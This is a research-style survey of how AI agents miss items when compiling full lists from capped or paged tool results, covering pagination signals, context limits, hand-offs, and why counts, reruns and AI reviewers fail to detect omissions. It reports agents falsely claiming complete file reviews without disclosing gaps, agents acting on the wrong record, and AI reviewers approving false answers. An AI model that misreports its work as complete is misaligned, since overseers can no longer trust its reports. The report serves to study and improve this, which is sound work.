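Sehgal and colleagues' trace from the 21-container system is closer to this situation. The container at fault didn't stand out, and its records were in the list that the cut removed. The agent identified it in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the cut. These numbers are small, and the three failures with the repaired harness show that missing data wasn't the only difficulty. All the experiments used one model and one harness on one kind of task.

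### When the list doesn't fit in the context window

If nothing shortens a large result, it may be too big for the model to accept. *InfoSeeker* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The paper's system uses three layers of agents to collect information from the web: a host that plans, managers that divide up each step, and workers that search. The task was to list every Zen-based processor AMD released through 2023, hundreds of products with 12 columns of data each.

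One search collected entire tables, and the input grew to 299,751 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). This was about 10% over the 272,000-token limit, and the model's interface rejected the whole input. The agent then produced a table of about 18 "representative" processors and advised the user to export the full list from a hardware website. Even if the full list had only 200 processors, 18 would be 9% of it.

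The agent disclosed the gap, but only in the text around the table, so a program that read only the table would have received 18 valid rows and no warning. Under InfoSeeker's instructions, the host should treat a partial answer in the requested format as better than none, which makes this outcome more likely. That may be sensible for someone browsing processors, but an error would be much safer for a job that uses the table as its manifest.

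A rough calculation can show in advance whether a list will fit. *STRATUM* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026), a second paper on what coding agents can see and remember, reports about 4.17 bytes of text per token across six software projects. At that rate, 1,340 full ticket records of 1,000 characters each would take about 321,000 tokens, which is over InfoSeeker's limit. The identifiers alone, at 10 characters each, would take about 3,200 tokens. Strings of digits often need more tokens than ordinary text, but even several times 3,200 would fit easily. A listing tool that can return only identifiers therefore avoids most of the problem.

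### Summaries of earlier messages

In a long job, the conversation can outgrow the context window even if the original list fitted. Harnesses then delete older messages or replace them with a summary. The list is especially vulnerable because the agent usually compiles it at the beginning.

A summary might read "found 1,340 open tickets and processed the first 200". That keeps the total but omits the identifiers of the other 1,140 tickets. The agent would have to search again, and by then some tickets would have closed and others opened. If the new search returned tickets in a different order, "the first 200" would no longer identify the ones the agent had finished.

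Keeping more of the conversation costs money because the harness resends it to the model at each step. In one comparison by Sehgal and colleagues, keeping 150,000 characters of history instead of 80,000 increased usage from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens. A company therefore has a financial reason to delete early messages sooner.

When less than 15% of the context window is free, Stratum, the memory system proposed in the second paper, removes the largest and least recently used material first. This could include a long manifest that the agent read an hour ago. But the agent can pin an item to prevent its removal, and Stratum reports whatever it removes. In such a system, the agent should pin the manifest from the start or keep it in a file outside the conversation.

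### Copying a long list

A model can also lose items even when the whole list is in its context. To write the manifest itself, it has to generate every identifier again, and it may skip one, repeat one or change a digit. If a changed digit produces the number of another real ticket, the manifest will have the right length and contain only valid identifiers, but one ticket will be missing.

Even a very low error rate matters when the list is long. If a model copies each identifier correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it copies all n identifiers correctly with probability pⁿ. The table shows this for assumed values of p.

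| Accuracy per identifier | Whole list correct, 100 items | 1,340 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 87% | 61% |

At 99.9% accuracy, a list of 1,340 tickets would contain one or two errors on average. That is a minor loss compared with a missed page of results. Real errors may cluster, for instance where neighboring identifiers look alike. The errors are avoidable, because a program can write the identifiers to a file without the model copying any of them.

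The Model Context Protocol documentation describes another way to avoid copying, called a handle. A tool stores data on the server and returns a short identifier, which the agent uses in later calls. The documentation's example is a shopping basket, but a server could store a manifest the same way. The agent would then have to copy one identifier instead of 1,340. Handles can expire, so the documentation recommends stating how long they last and returning a clear error when one has expired. A job that runs for several days would need a handle that lasts at least that long.

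### Hand-offs between agents

Large jobs often use several agents, and each has to pass its results to the next. In a campaign with 554 workers, Sehgal and colleagues found that 98, or 18%, passed on nothing. Reporting was voluntary, and the system treated silence as "nothing found". Some of the 98 may have found nothing, but the agent that combined the results could not tell which. About half of all the workers stopped exactly at their step limit, which suggests that many had more to do.

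The same thing could happen when several agents compile a manifest together. Suppose 20 workers each list one department's open tickets, and one reaches its step limit before reporting. The coordinating agent merges the other 19 lists, and the missing department appears to have no open tickets. The gap would be visible if every worker had to return a list, even an empty one, and state that it had finished. Sehgal and colleagues made the hand-off automatic in their repaired harness.

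Items can also be lost after a worker has reported all of them. In InfoSeeker, workers keep the complete tool outputs, managers combine the workers' results into a summary, and the host receives only the summary, to keep its context small. But if a manager leaves out three items, the host can't check the original results to discover the omission. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by instructing the host not to ask managers to shorten data unless the user has requested it.

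Later steps depend on the shortened list. In one run, InfoSeeker had to find the three-star Michelin restaurants in Paris with their cuisines and addresses. The first step listed restaurant names, the second created a separate subtask for each of ten restaurants, and the final table had ten rows. If the first step had missed a restaurant, no worker would have looked up its address, and the table would have had nine rows, with no empty cell to show that one was missing.

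### Tools that always report what is missing

Some tools avoid silent losses by showing in every response whether the result is partial. Stratum calls its tools "page-safe". Each response contains the requested content, a short hint about what is on the page, the current page number, the total number of pages, a has_more flag and the number of tokens the agent has left. A file too long for one response is split into pages of a fixed number of characters, so the agent can tell that it has read, for example, page 1 of 3.

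Ordinary retrieval tools rank the stored items by relevance, return the top few and drop the rest without notice. This works well for a question with one answer. If an agent used such a tool to list every contract that mentions a supplier, the number of contracts in its manifest would depend on how many results the tool was set to return.

Sehgal and colleagues tested a prototype with four of Stratum's nine tools. An agent that inherited notes from an earlier session found the file responsible for a bug in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent without notes. This comparison measures the value of the notes but doesn't show whether the page information made either agent read more completely.

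Coolify, a platform for hosting applications, already offers tools with a similar design. According to Coolify's *Pagination*, most of its list tools return 50 items by default and 100 at most, along with the total number of items and pages. If there is another page, the response also includes the name of the tool to call next and the exact settings, including the original filters. An agent with 120 applications to list can copy those settings twice to collect all three pages, then compare the length of its list with the total.

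The same set of tools includes a search that doesn't split its results into pages. It returns 25 results by default and at most 50, so an agent that used it to find the 120 applications would get no more than 42% of them. Ten other tools return everything at once. So even within one product, a response without page information may be complete or cut short, depending on which tool the agent called.

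Page information also leaves the agent to decide whether to request more pages. Stratum is designed this way so that an agent that finds its answer on page 2 of 3 can stop and save tokens. A manifest needs all three pages, so ordinary code should request pages until none remain and report an error if the number of identifiers it collected doesn't match the total.

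## Do agents notice that a list is partial and fetch the rest?

Some agents fetch the rest of a list if a tool result includes a sign that more items exist. In small tests, the newest models do this every time, while many older ones ignore the sign. Without a sign, even the newest models usually treat a partial result as complete. Most of the tests use tasks that need only one item, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a list of thousands.

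### Logs of agents at work

In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined session logs from a program that connects coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, to seven online services, including two project trackers. When a service returned more text than the agent's limit for one result, the program passed on only the first chunk. This could happen often. For example, 37% of requests for epics (large work items in a project tracker) returned more than 8,000 tokens. Petrova and colleagues found no agents that used a cursor to request a second chunk. After a shortened result, the agents went on to their next step.

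The zero is striking but hard to interpret. Petrova and colleagues don't report how many results the program shortened, so we don't know how many chances the agents had to fetch the rest. They also don't describe what sign the agents got that items were missing. They counted only requests with a cursor, so an agent that ran a new, narrower search would presumably have counted as not following up.

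The finding also comes from a single program. Two outside teams contributed data from their own Claude Code logs, covering 689 and 221 sessions, compared with 2,607 in the main set. Petrova and colleagues used these data to check how often the file an agent needed came first in its search results, but not whether agents had requested a second chunk.

Stopping after the first chunk may often have been sensible, since a coding agent usually needs a particular file or issue and has no reason to read on once it finds it. In a separate test, Petrova and colleagues gave five models lists of candidate files for 100 coding tasks and asked which file contained the relevant code. Sorting the lists by keyword raised the share of tasks with the right file first from 50% to at least 70%, but changed each model's accuracy by less than three percentage points. The models could usually find the file wherever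 it was in the chunk. An agent compiling a list of 200 issues, however, needs to keep reading. If it stops after a first chunk of 50, manifest recall is 25%.

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, found that agents responded to cuts in tool output much more often. They studied 600 published runs in which two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, worked on software problems in two harnesses. Among 56,164 tool results, they found 518 with a marker showing that the harness had cut the output. Of these markers, 468 came with advice on getting the missing content, such as narrowing the search. The other 50 gave no advice.

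The agent's next action was a narrower request 76.9% of the time after a marker with advice, and 44.0% of the time after one without advice. Only one agent ended its run after a marker with advice, and no agent repeated the identical command after either kind.

The advice probably helped, but this was not an experiment. The two kinds of marker may have come from different tools or harnesses, which could also affect what agents do next. With only 50 bare-marker cases, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%, although even 58% is well below 76.9%. The dataset also excludes runs that reached their step limit, so it would miss agents that kept rereading a long output until they ran out of steps.

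Kumar and Pandey did not check whether the agents recovered the missing content. Narrowing a search can also be the wrong response when the agent is building a manifest. Suppose an agent's search of the 1,340-ticket queue stops at 1,000, so it narrows the search to billing tickets and gets 300. That helps answer a question about billing, but to list the whole queue, the agent would need a series of narrower searches that together cover every ticket, such as one for each month in which customers opened tickets.

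### An experiment with two matching records

The experiments in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* control what the agent sees. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match. The agent has tools to search, open a record and permanently cancel a reservation. It should find out which reservation the user means before canceling either one.

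The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and ran each five times, for 80 runs per agent in each condition. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, separately, three of the newest Claude and GPT models. The table shows how often the agents took the permanent action.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
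| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Both of two matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

The case in the third row is the closest to a paged list. The search returned one reservation, a total of two and a has_more flag, and the agent could get the second reservation with one more search. Earlier agents opened the second reservation in 855 of 2,880 runs (30%). They took the action in 8% of the runs where they had opened it, compared with 74% of the runs where they had not. The three newest models opened it in all 240 of their runs and never took the action.

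Results varied widely among the earlier agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash opened the second record in every run, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in more than 90% of runs. Seven others, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Coder Next, never opened it. A company therefore can't assume, without testing the model it plans to use, that a recent model will fetch the rest of a list when a total or a flag shows that it is partial.

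The last row is the most important for manifests. When nothing indicated a second reservation, the newest models acted almost as often as when only one existed. This was reasonable because the researchers had described the tool as if it returned every match.

### Seeing the count without fetching the record

Agents that failed to open the second record could usually say how many records matched. Qwen3 Coder Next correctly answered two in 99% of runs when asked for the count. But when asked to act, it never opened the second record, and in 95% of runs it acted on one of the matches. Some other models mentioned the count in their reasoning and then acted anyway. So asking an agent whether a list is partial is a poor test of whether it will fetch the rest.

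More reasoning made a large difference for one model, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers ran it at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Opened the second record | Acted with two matches | Acted with one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 95% | 100% |
| Medium | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| High | 95% | 3% | 96% |

The model became more careful when there were two matches but still acted almost every time there was only one. On large jobs, a company might choose a low effort setting to save money, and that setting could determine whether the agent requests the next page.

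A general instruction to be careful was less useful. The researchers added a line telling agents not to choose for the user if a description fits more than one record. With a count of two, this cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54% to 9%, but they opened the second record in only 32% of runs, up from 30%. Many agents also became reluctant to act on clear requests. When there was only one match, 16 of the 36 acted in at most a quarter of runs. The instruction mostly made agents stop or ask instead of looking further. The advice in Kumar and Pandey's data was more specific, because it explained how to get the missing content.

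A user's claim can also prompt an agent to check when it visibly contradicts the record the agent is working on. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete an object such as a folder, and the search result showed that the folder contained one item. When the user also said that the folder was empty, earlier agents looked up the item in 42% of runs, compared with 13% when the user didn't say this. They were also much less likely to delete the folder.

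A false claim about how many records matched had the opposite effect. When the user said there was only one reservation but the search counted two, earlier agents that reliably handled clear requests acted in 78% of runs, up from 65%. The claim cut the share of runs in which GLM-4.7 opened the second record from 79% to 5%. The newest models opened it every time, even with the claim.

These results suggest caution about putting an expected total in a bulk prompt. A correct total could help an agent notice that its list is incomplete. But if the prompt is "categorize the 1,000 open tickets" and there are 1,340, an older model could be less likely to look for the other 340. The experiments did not test bulk work, so the size of either effect on a long list is unknown.

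### Limits stated only in the tool's description

WorkBench has 690 office tasks set in a simulated workplace whose calendar holds 300 events. Many of its search tools return at most five results, so an agent that needs more has to run several searches. One model in *WorkBench Revisited* treated five calendar events as the whole set. It had been told about the limit, but only in the tool's description. *WorkBench Revisited* reports that the limit "occasionally trips up frontier LLMs" but doesn't give an error rate or name the models.

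The overall scores give only a rough upper limit on how many failures this mistake caused. The best of 24 models, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks, so its limit is 16 failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74.8%, so its limit is 174, which is too high to be informative. Even Fable 5's low limit doesn't show how often it would stop at five results when it needed more, because the paper doesn't report how many tasks need more than five. WorkBench also grades the final state of the simulated data, so an agent can overlook events and still pass if those events don't affect the outcome.

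The reservation experiment shows more directly how weak this kind of warning is. Stating the limit in the tool's description made earlier agents no less likely to act. The newest models acted in 38% to 81% of runs when the limit was in the description, compared with 3% to 14% when the search result included a note. Placement may explain much of that difference, since an agent reads a note in the result just as it decides what to do next. But the wording also differed. The note warned that other reservations might match, while the description said only that the tool returned the first match.

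Sometimes an agent can't complete a task even if it notices the limit. WorkBench originally included tasks to assign work to the person with the fewest or most tasks. The agent had to count tasks across a whole project board, but the search returned at most five, and no tool listed the people. The benchmark's developers solved this in a revision by raising the search's cap to 200. A company can also change the tool if it controls the connection to its source system.

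### Explicit rules for reading every page

A developer can also tell the agent exactly how to page through a collection. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PORA*, do this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to complete tasks across simulated apps such as a phone, a shopping site and a payment service. PORA itself is a method for deciding how much reasoning an agent should use at each step. The paging rules are part of a long prompt that asks the model to plan its work before it starts:

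- If the task covers "all" or "every" item in a collection, read pages until the end and keep track of which sources and pages are done.
- If a collection appears to contain exactly five items, request the first page again with a limit of 20, because five may be the default page size.
- Add the items from every page to one running list, so that later pages never replace earlier ones.
- When searching text messages, start at page 0 with 20 messages per page and continue until a short or empty page.
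- If several people's replies matter, page through each person's messages separately.

Suppose a collection holds 23 items. An agent's first request might return five, which the agent could easily mistake for the whole collection. Under these rules, the agent requests page 0 again with a limit of 20 and gets 20 items, then requests page 1 and gets the last three. It stops there because the page has fewer than 20 items, and its running list has all 23.

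Rules this specific may not work elsewhere. Jira Cloud can return a short page before the end of a list, so an agent following the text-message rule could stop too early. The five-item rule wouldn't catch a partial list from a search that returns 25 results by default. It also wouldn't help with a WorkBench search, where the agent can't request a larger page and has to narrow the search instead.

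Yan and colleagues did not test PORA without its paging rules, so their results do not isolate the rules' effect. PORA completed 129 of 417 AppWorld tasks (30.9%), compared with 114 (27.3%) for the best competing method, but the two methods also planned their work and allocated reasoning differently. The overall difference is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points worse to 7.7 points better. The rules are useful mainly as examples of instructions that a developer could test.

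### Why the results differ

The studies measured different responses from different agents. The table compares the results that include a follow-up rate.

| Source | Agents | Sign that items were missing | Follow-up counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | Several coding agents | Not described | Request for a second chunk | 0% |
| Kumar and Pandey | Two open-weight models | Marker without advice | Narrower request | 44% |
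| Kumar and Pandey | Two open-weight models | Marker with advice | Narrower request | 77% |
| *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* | 36 earlier agents | Count of two and a flag | Opening the second record | 30% |
| *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* | Three newest models | Count of two and a flag | Opening the second record | 100% |

The largest gap, between 0% and 77%, could come partly from what the researchers counted as a follow-up. A coding agent that receives a long search result may run a more precise search instead of fetching the next chunk. Petrova and colleagues would not have counted that search as a follow-up, but Kumar and Pandey would have. Both results could therefore be accurate even if the agents behaved similarly.

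The 30% and 100% results are much easier to compare because the tasks and the sign were the same. Model generation clearly matters there, although the newest models also ran through a different connection and come from only two companies. The results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that part of the improvement may come from more reasoning. The sign also matters, since the newest models went from never acting to almost always acting when the researchers removed the sign.

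An agent depends much more on a total or a next-page flag when the task needs every item than when it needs just one. It can tell when it has what it needs to fix a bug or cancel a reservation, but when it has to list every ticket, the tickets themselves don't show whether any are missing.

None of these studies measured what share of a long list an agent collects. In the reservation experiment, the agent needed only one search to get the rest. A queue of 1,340 tickets at 25 per page would take 53 requests after the first page. If an agent decided separately whether to make each request, with a 99% chance of continuing, it would reach the last page only 59% of the time. Real agents might do better, since one that writes a loop in code decides only once, or worse, as the earlier pages fill the context window. A success rate measured on two records doesn't show which is more likely.

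### Do better models make an independent manifest unnecessary?

Some evidence suggests that agents do notice when a list is partial and fetch the rest. The newest models opened the second record every time the search's count included it, even when the user wrongly said there was only one. On WorkBench, the best completion rate rose from 43% in 2024 to 98% in 2026, although the developers also corrected some unfair tasks in between. If models keep improving, they might check every total and request every page without help, which would make a separate list unnecessary.

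This argument is strongest when the tools report what they leave out and much weaker when they don't, as the researchers showed with a simulated retail help desk. A customer gives the agent a name and zip code, and the lookup tool returns the first account that matches. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code, placed so that the tool returned the wrong account. They ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol on 40 conversations each, with a simulated customer who could give a street address if asked.

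The two models made changes to the wrong account in 18 of the 80 conversations. When the tool instead returned both matching accounts, they never changed the wrong one and completed 36 of the tasks, up from two. The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the tool's output.

A bulk job can create the same situation on a larger scale whenever a tool gives no sign that there are more results. In the researchers' survey, about two in five capped toolkit and MCP tools gave no such sign. The paper also proves that if an agent's tools look identical in two situations, the agent is equally likely to act before asking in both.

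A good model might suspect that a list is partial without an explicit sign. If it receives exactly 100 results, it might request another page, as PORA's rules require when a collection has exactly five items. This works if the tool accepts a page number or a cursor. Otherwise, the agent can only report its doubt or look for another source. A partial list also won't always have a suspicious total. If permissions hide one project's tickets, the agent might receive an ordinary-looking 1,187.

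Doubting every list also causes problems. In the reservation experiment, the note that other records might match made the newest models hold back even when only one record existed, and they acted in just 4% to 13% of those runs. The note appeared whether or not there were other matches, so the models couldn't tell the two cases apart. An agent that doubted every list this way would interrupt its users about complete lists as often as about partial ones.

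Better models should miss fewer items when a tool gives a reliable total and a way to reach every item. An independent manifest is most useful when a tool doesn't provide both, because it supplies the missing information. For example, an agent that starts with 1,340 ticket identifiers can compare them with the 1,000 its search returned and see which 340 are missing.

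## Why do matching counts and AI reviewers fail to reveal the missing items?

A company might check a bulk job by comparing counts, running the agent again or asking a second model to review the result. These checks often rely on the same tool output as the agent. If that output is the same whether the list is complete or shortened, the checks can't show which one the agent had.

### When two archives give the same output

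Suppose a search tool returns at most 20 documents and doesn't indicate whether more exist. In one archive, exactly 20 documents match a search. In another, 4,772 match, and the first 20 are the same as in the first archive. The tool returns the same text for both, so a reviewer that receives only this text cannot tell them apart. If it approves the complete list 95% of the time, it also approves the incomplete one 95% of the time. A stricter reviewer that rejects the incomplete list 90% of the time rejects the complete list just as often.

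*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* proves a more general version of this for an agent that can read records before acting, such as before canceling a reservation. The proof compares two worlds, w and w′, which may contain different records but give the agent the same instructions. The agent's policy, π, includes its model, its prompt and any added checks. At each step, the policy uses everything the agent has read so far to decide whether to read more, ask the user a question or act.

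Let P(w, π) be the probability distribution of the agent's transcript up to its first move that isn't a read, and let α(w, π) be the probability that this move is the action. Then:

if TV(P(w, π), P(w′, π)) ≤ ε, then |α(w, π) − α(w′, π)| ≤ ε.

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of transcripts differs between the two worlds. If every read open to the agent returns results with the same distribution in both worlds, the distance is zero and the agent acts equally often in both. This is because the agent starts from the same instructions in both worlds, so it chooses its first read with the same probabilities. The results of that read have the same distribution, so the agent's next choice does too, and this continues until it stops reading.

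The paper is about acting on one record when two match. It doesn't discuss manifests, so applying the bound to them extends its result. The action becomes "approve this list", w is the archive with 20 matches, and w′ is the archive with 4,772. The argument still works because approving a list is also a choice based on the transcript.

The bound also applies when the outputs differ only occasionally. Suppose the tool prints a timeout warning in 5% of searches of the larger archive and never in searches of the smaller one, and its output is otherwise the same. Then ε is 0.05, and a reviewer that approves the complete list 98% of the time must approve the short one at least 93% of the time.

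The paper also shows that if two worlds look the same to the agent, adding a check that relies on the transcript to make it more careful lowers its rate of acting by the same amount in both. The check could be a line in the prompt, a second model or extra reads of a kind the agent could already make. In the reservation experiment, telling agents not to choose for the user cut acting on a single match by more than 20 points for most earlier agents. But when the search returned only the first match, every agent's rate of acting when one match existed stayed within nine points of its rate when two existed. By the same reasoning, telling a reviewer to "make sure the list is complete" could make it reject more lists, but it would reject complete and short ones equally often.

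A reviewer told that the search often stops at 20 items can do better by rejecting every list of exactly 20, since few complete lists have that length. This rule fails when permissions have shortened the list, as does an agent's suspicion of round totals.

The same problem occurs in mathematics. *Grading the Graders* (2026) calls it the "completeness blind spot" and gives the example of a missed root of an equation. Someone who solves x³ = x and finds only 0 and 1 can confirm both by substitution, but this does not reveal that −1 is also a solution.

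Tests of automatic checkers may leave out such cases. *VerifierBench* (2026), which measures how well models write programs that check agents' work, doesn't allow two cases in the same task to give a checker identical information but require opposite verdicts. The rule is reasonable because no checker could get both right, but it means that a high score doesn't show how a checker would handle a shortened list.

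### An archive search that "found" 20 of 4,772 documents

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a digitized archive of 17,807 documents. The assistant's date search fetched at most 20 documents. The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920, but the search output for that year began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that used this output as a manifest would have 0.4% of the matching documents. The same could happen for 90 different years.

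Jeffries tested how much the wording mattered with 40 cases, ten for each of four problems in the system's tool output. Each case described the same tool result in two ways. For 1920, the new wording began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and warned that the other 4,752 were not listed. Both versions then listed the same 20 entries.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question about every version five times, for 1,200 runs in total. The main results for agents exclude eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading, leaving 120 answers for each problem and wording. Two models graded the answers against lists of permitted and forbidden claims, and a person settled their disagreements.

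Jeffries then tested reviewers separately. For each of the 40 cases, they received a prewritten false answer and had to judge whether the tool output supported it. In the 1920 case, the answer claimed that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from that year and that the search had returned them all. Three reviewers, one from each model family, judged the same answer with each wording.

| What the old wording left out | Unsupported answers, old wording | Unsupported answers, new wording | False answers accepted, old wording | False answers accepted, new wording |
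|---|---|---|---|---|
| More results existed | 74 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Part of a long text was never searched | 120 of 120 | 9 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A page number was an estimate | 120 of 120 | 24 of 120 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 120 of 120 | 113 of 120 | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The first row covers capped results. Agents made an unsupported claim about the total in 62% of their answers with the old wording and in none with the new wording. Reviewers accepted every false answer under the old wording and rejected every one under the new. Two reviewers from other companies also judged each of the 74 unsupported answers that agents had actually written, and accepted them in 136 of 148 judgments.

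The 62% figure understates the problem for bulk work. The grading rules forbade a false total for the archive but allowed statements such as "the search found 20 documents", which is accurate but omits the other 4,752. An agent building a manifest would list the same 20 documents however it phrased its answer.

The second row matters when an agent searches long files to decide which ones belong on a list. The archive's text search covered only the first 1,000,000 characters of each field, but when it found nothing, it reported that it had searched the full text. In one document, the search term first appeared 72 characters past the limit, so an agent listing every document that contained the term would have left it out.

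The identifier problem can put the wrong items on a list. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and all but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. If an agent used document numbers in a job that needed scans, almost every entry would open and the count would be right, but the scans would be wrong. Labeling the numbers barely helped, and Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction between the two kinds of number.

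### What the reviewers needed

The reviewers might have accepted false answers because the question was too narrow. An answer can match the tool output, and so count as supported, but still be wrong about the archive. Jeffries checked this with 46 false answers that agents had written from the old wording about capped results and partly searched texts. Two reviewers judged each answer under four conditions, with these acceptance rates:

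| Question to the reviewer | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

Asking about correctness made no real difference when the reviewers had only the tool output, because nothing in it contradicted the answers. Giving them the facts helped, but reviewers who were asked whether the answers were supported still accepted 61% of them, perhaps because the answers matched the tool output. Reviewers rejected every false answer only when they had the facts and were asked about correctness. A company that gives its reviewer the true number of tickets should therefore also ask whether the agent's report is correct.

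All 46 answers were false, so the zero doesn't measure how often the same reviewers would reject a correct answer. Jeffries also didn't compare a shortened list with a complete list that produced the same text, so the results fit the bound but don't test it directly.

The study has other limits. All the cases come from one system, and Jeffries selected them because its tool output was known to be faulty, so the rates don't show how common such failures are. Each agent received one tool result and answered once, though in the real system it could have searched again. The new wording also combined facts with instructions, such as telling the agent in a text-search case not to report that the term was absent. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions.

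*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent tasks, also identifies shared information as the main difficulty in checking agents' work. It cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents pointed out 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. A list cut short by a cap is harder still to catch, because each entry on it is correct.

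### What a processed-count check can find

In the 1,340-ticket queue, where the search returns at most 1,000 tickets, different checks find different errors. The table applies when the processed-count check compares ticket identifiers and someone compares the results of the two runs or the two agents.

| Error | Processed-count check | Rerun by the same agent | Second agent with the same tools |
|---|---|---|---|
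| The agent skips a listed ticket | Finds it | Finds it if the second run includes the ticket | Finds it if the second agent includes the ticket |
| The agent puts a ticket in the wrong category | Misses it | Finds it if the runs disagree | Finds it if the agents disagree |
| The agent stops before the last available page | Misses it | Finds it if the second run continues | Finds it if the second agent continues |
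| No available tool call returns the ticket or a sign of it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A processed-count check compares the agent's list with a log of its work. This check is worth doing because skipped items can matter a great deal. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files that they gave agents to review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file.

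Dividing the work among more agents doesn't replace the check. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, more runs touched every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the runs that were still incomplete ended with a report that didn't disclose the gap.

The check also doesn't show how thoroughly the agent read each item. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent received fewer than half of the lines, but a log of opened files would show these runs as complete.

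The check also can't find the 340 tickets that never reached the list. Recounting the list gives 1,000, and so does rerunning the search and counting its rows. The check can help find missing tickets only if the total comes from somewhere else, such as a separate count in the source system.

### What a rerun can find

A rerun finds errors that vary between runs, but agents tend to repeat their methods. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings, and ran each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request. The average similarity between runs was 0.87, where 1 means two runs used the same tools in the same order. The details of each request, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, averaging 0.69. These were older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet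 4, so current models could score differently.

If an agent searches for contracts about "refunds" in one run and "reimbursements" in another, the second run may find contracts that the first missed. But if both runs ask for all open tickets, they reach the same cap.

Suppose the search returns the same 1,000 tickets every time, and each run loses a random 2% of them when it copies the list. One run lists 980 tickets on average, so manifest recall is 73.1%. Combining two runs raises the average to 999.6 tickets and manifest recall to 74.6%, and more runs can't raise recall above that. The two lists would also share about 98% of their tickets, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that they were complete.

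Running the search twice can expose the cap if the queue changes between runs. Suppose the search sorts tickets by their latest update, and customers reply to 30 of the 340 missing tickets before the second run. Those tickets move to the top, so the second list includes 30 that weren't on the first. If those 30 were already open at the cutoff, the first list must have been incomplete. The comparison doesn't show how many tickets are still missing.

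Agreement between reruns helps catch some errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer each of 200 questions ten times. The questions required combining information from several paragraphs. Three of the models were 74% to 82% accurate on a single run, and 87% or 88% accurate on questions where three runs agreed. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points.

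Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to systematic errors, in which an early wrong step leads the agent to the same wrong answer on repeated runs. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the agent followed only one or two distinct sequences of actions across all ten runs and its most common answer was wrong. A fixed search cap would cause this kind of error, and comparing reruns wouldn't reveal it.

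### What a second agent can find

A second agent that can use the tools has an advantage over a reviewer that only reads the first agent's transcript. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that the transcript may leave out evidence about the final state of the task, so the reviewer can judge only what the first agent recorded. A second agent can run its own searches, and if it searched the ticket queue month by month, it could find all 1,340 tickets with the same tool that returned 1,000 to the first agent.

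The bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every read available to the agent returns the same result in both worlds. If a tool accepts a page number, the second page will differ between a queue of 1,000 tickets and one of 1,340, unless the cap blocks it. A different model might then be an improvement, since some models in the reservation experiment never opened the second record and others always did. Tickets that the shared account doesn't have permission to see would remain hidden from both agents.

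Research on software suggests that a second agent is valuable even though agents share errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran a million inputs through 48 programs that various coding agents had written from the same specification. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

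Combining the programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. A second agent could similarly catch many of the first agent's mistakes in categorizing tickets. But a shortened tool result is more like a faulty specification, because both agents start from it.

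AI reviewers also share errors when they have the evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would have.

To estimate how much independent evidence a group of reviewers provides, Hossain and colleagues use the formula

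effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

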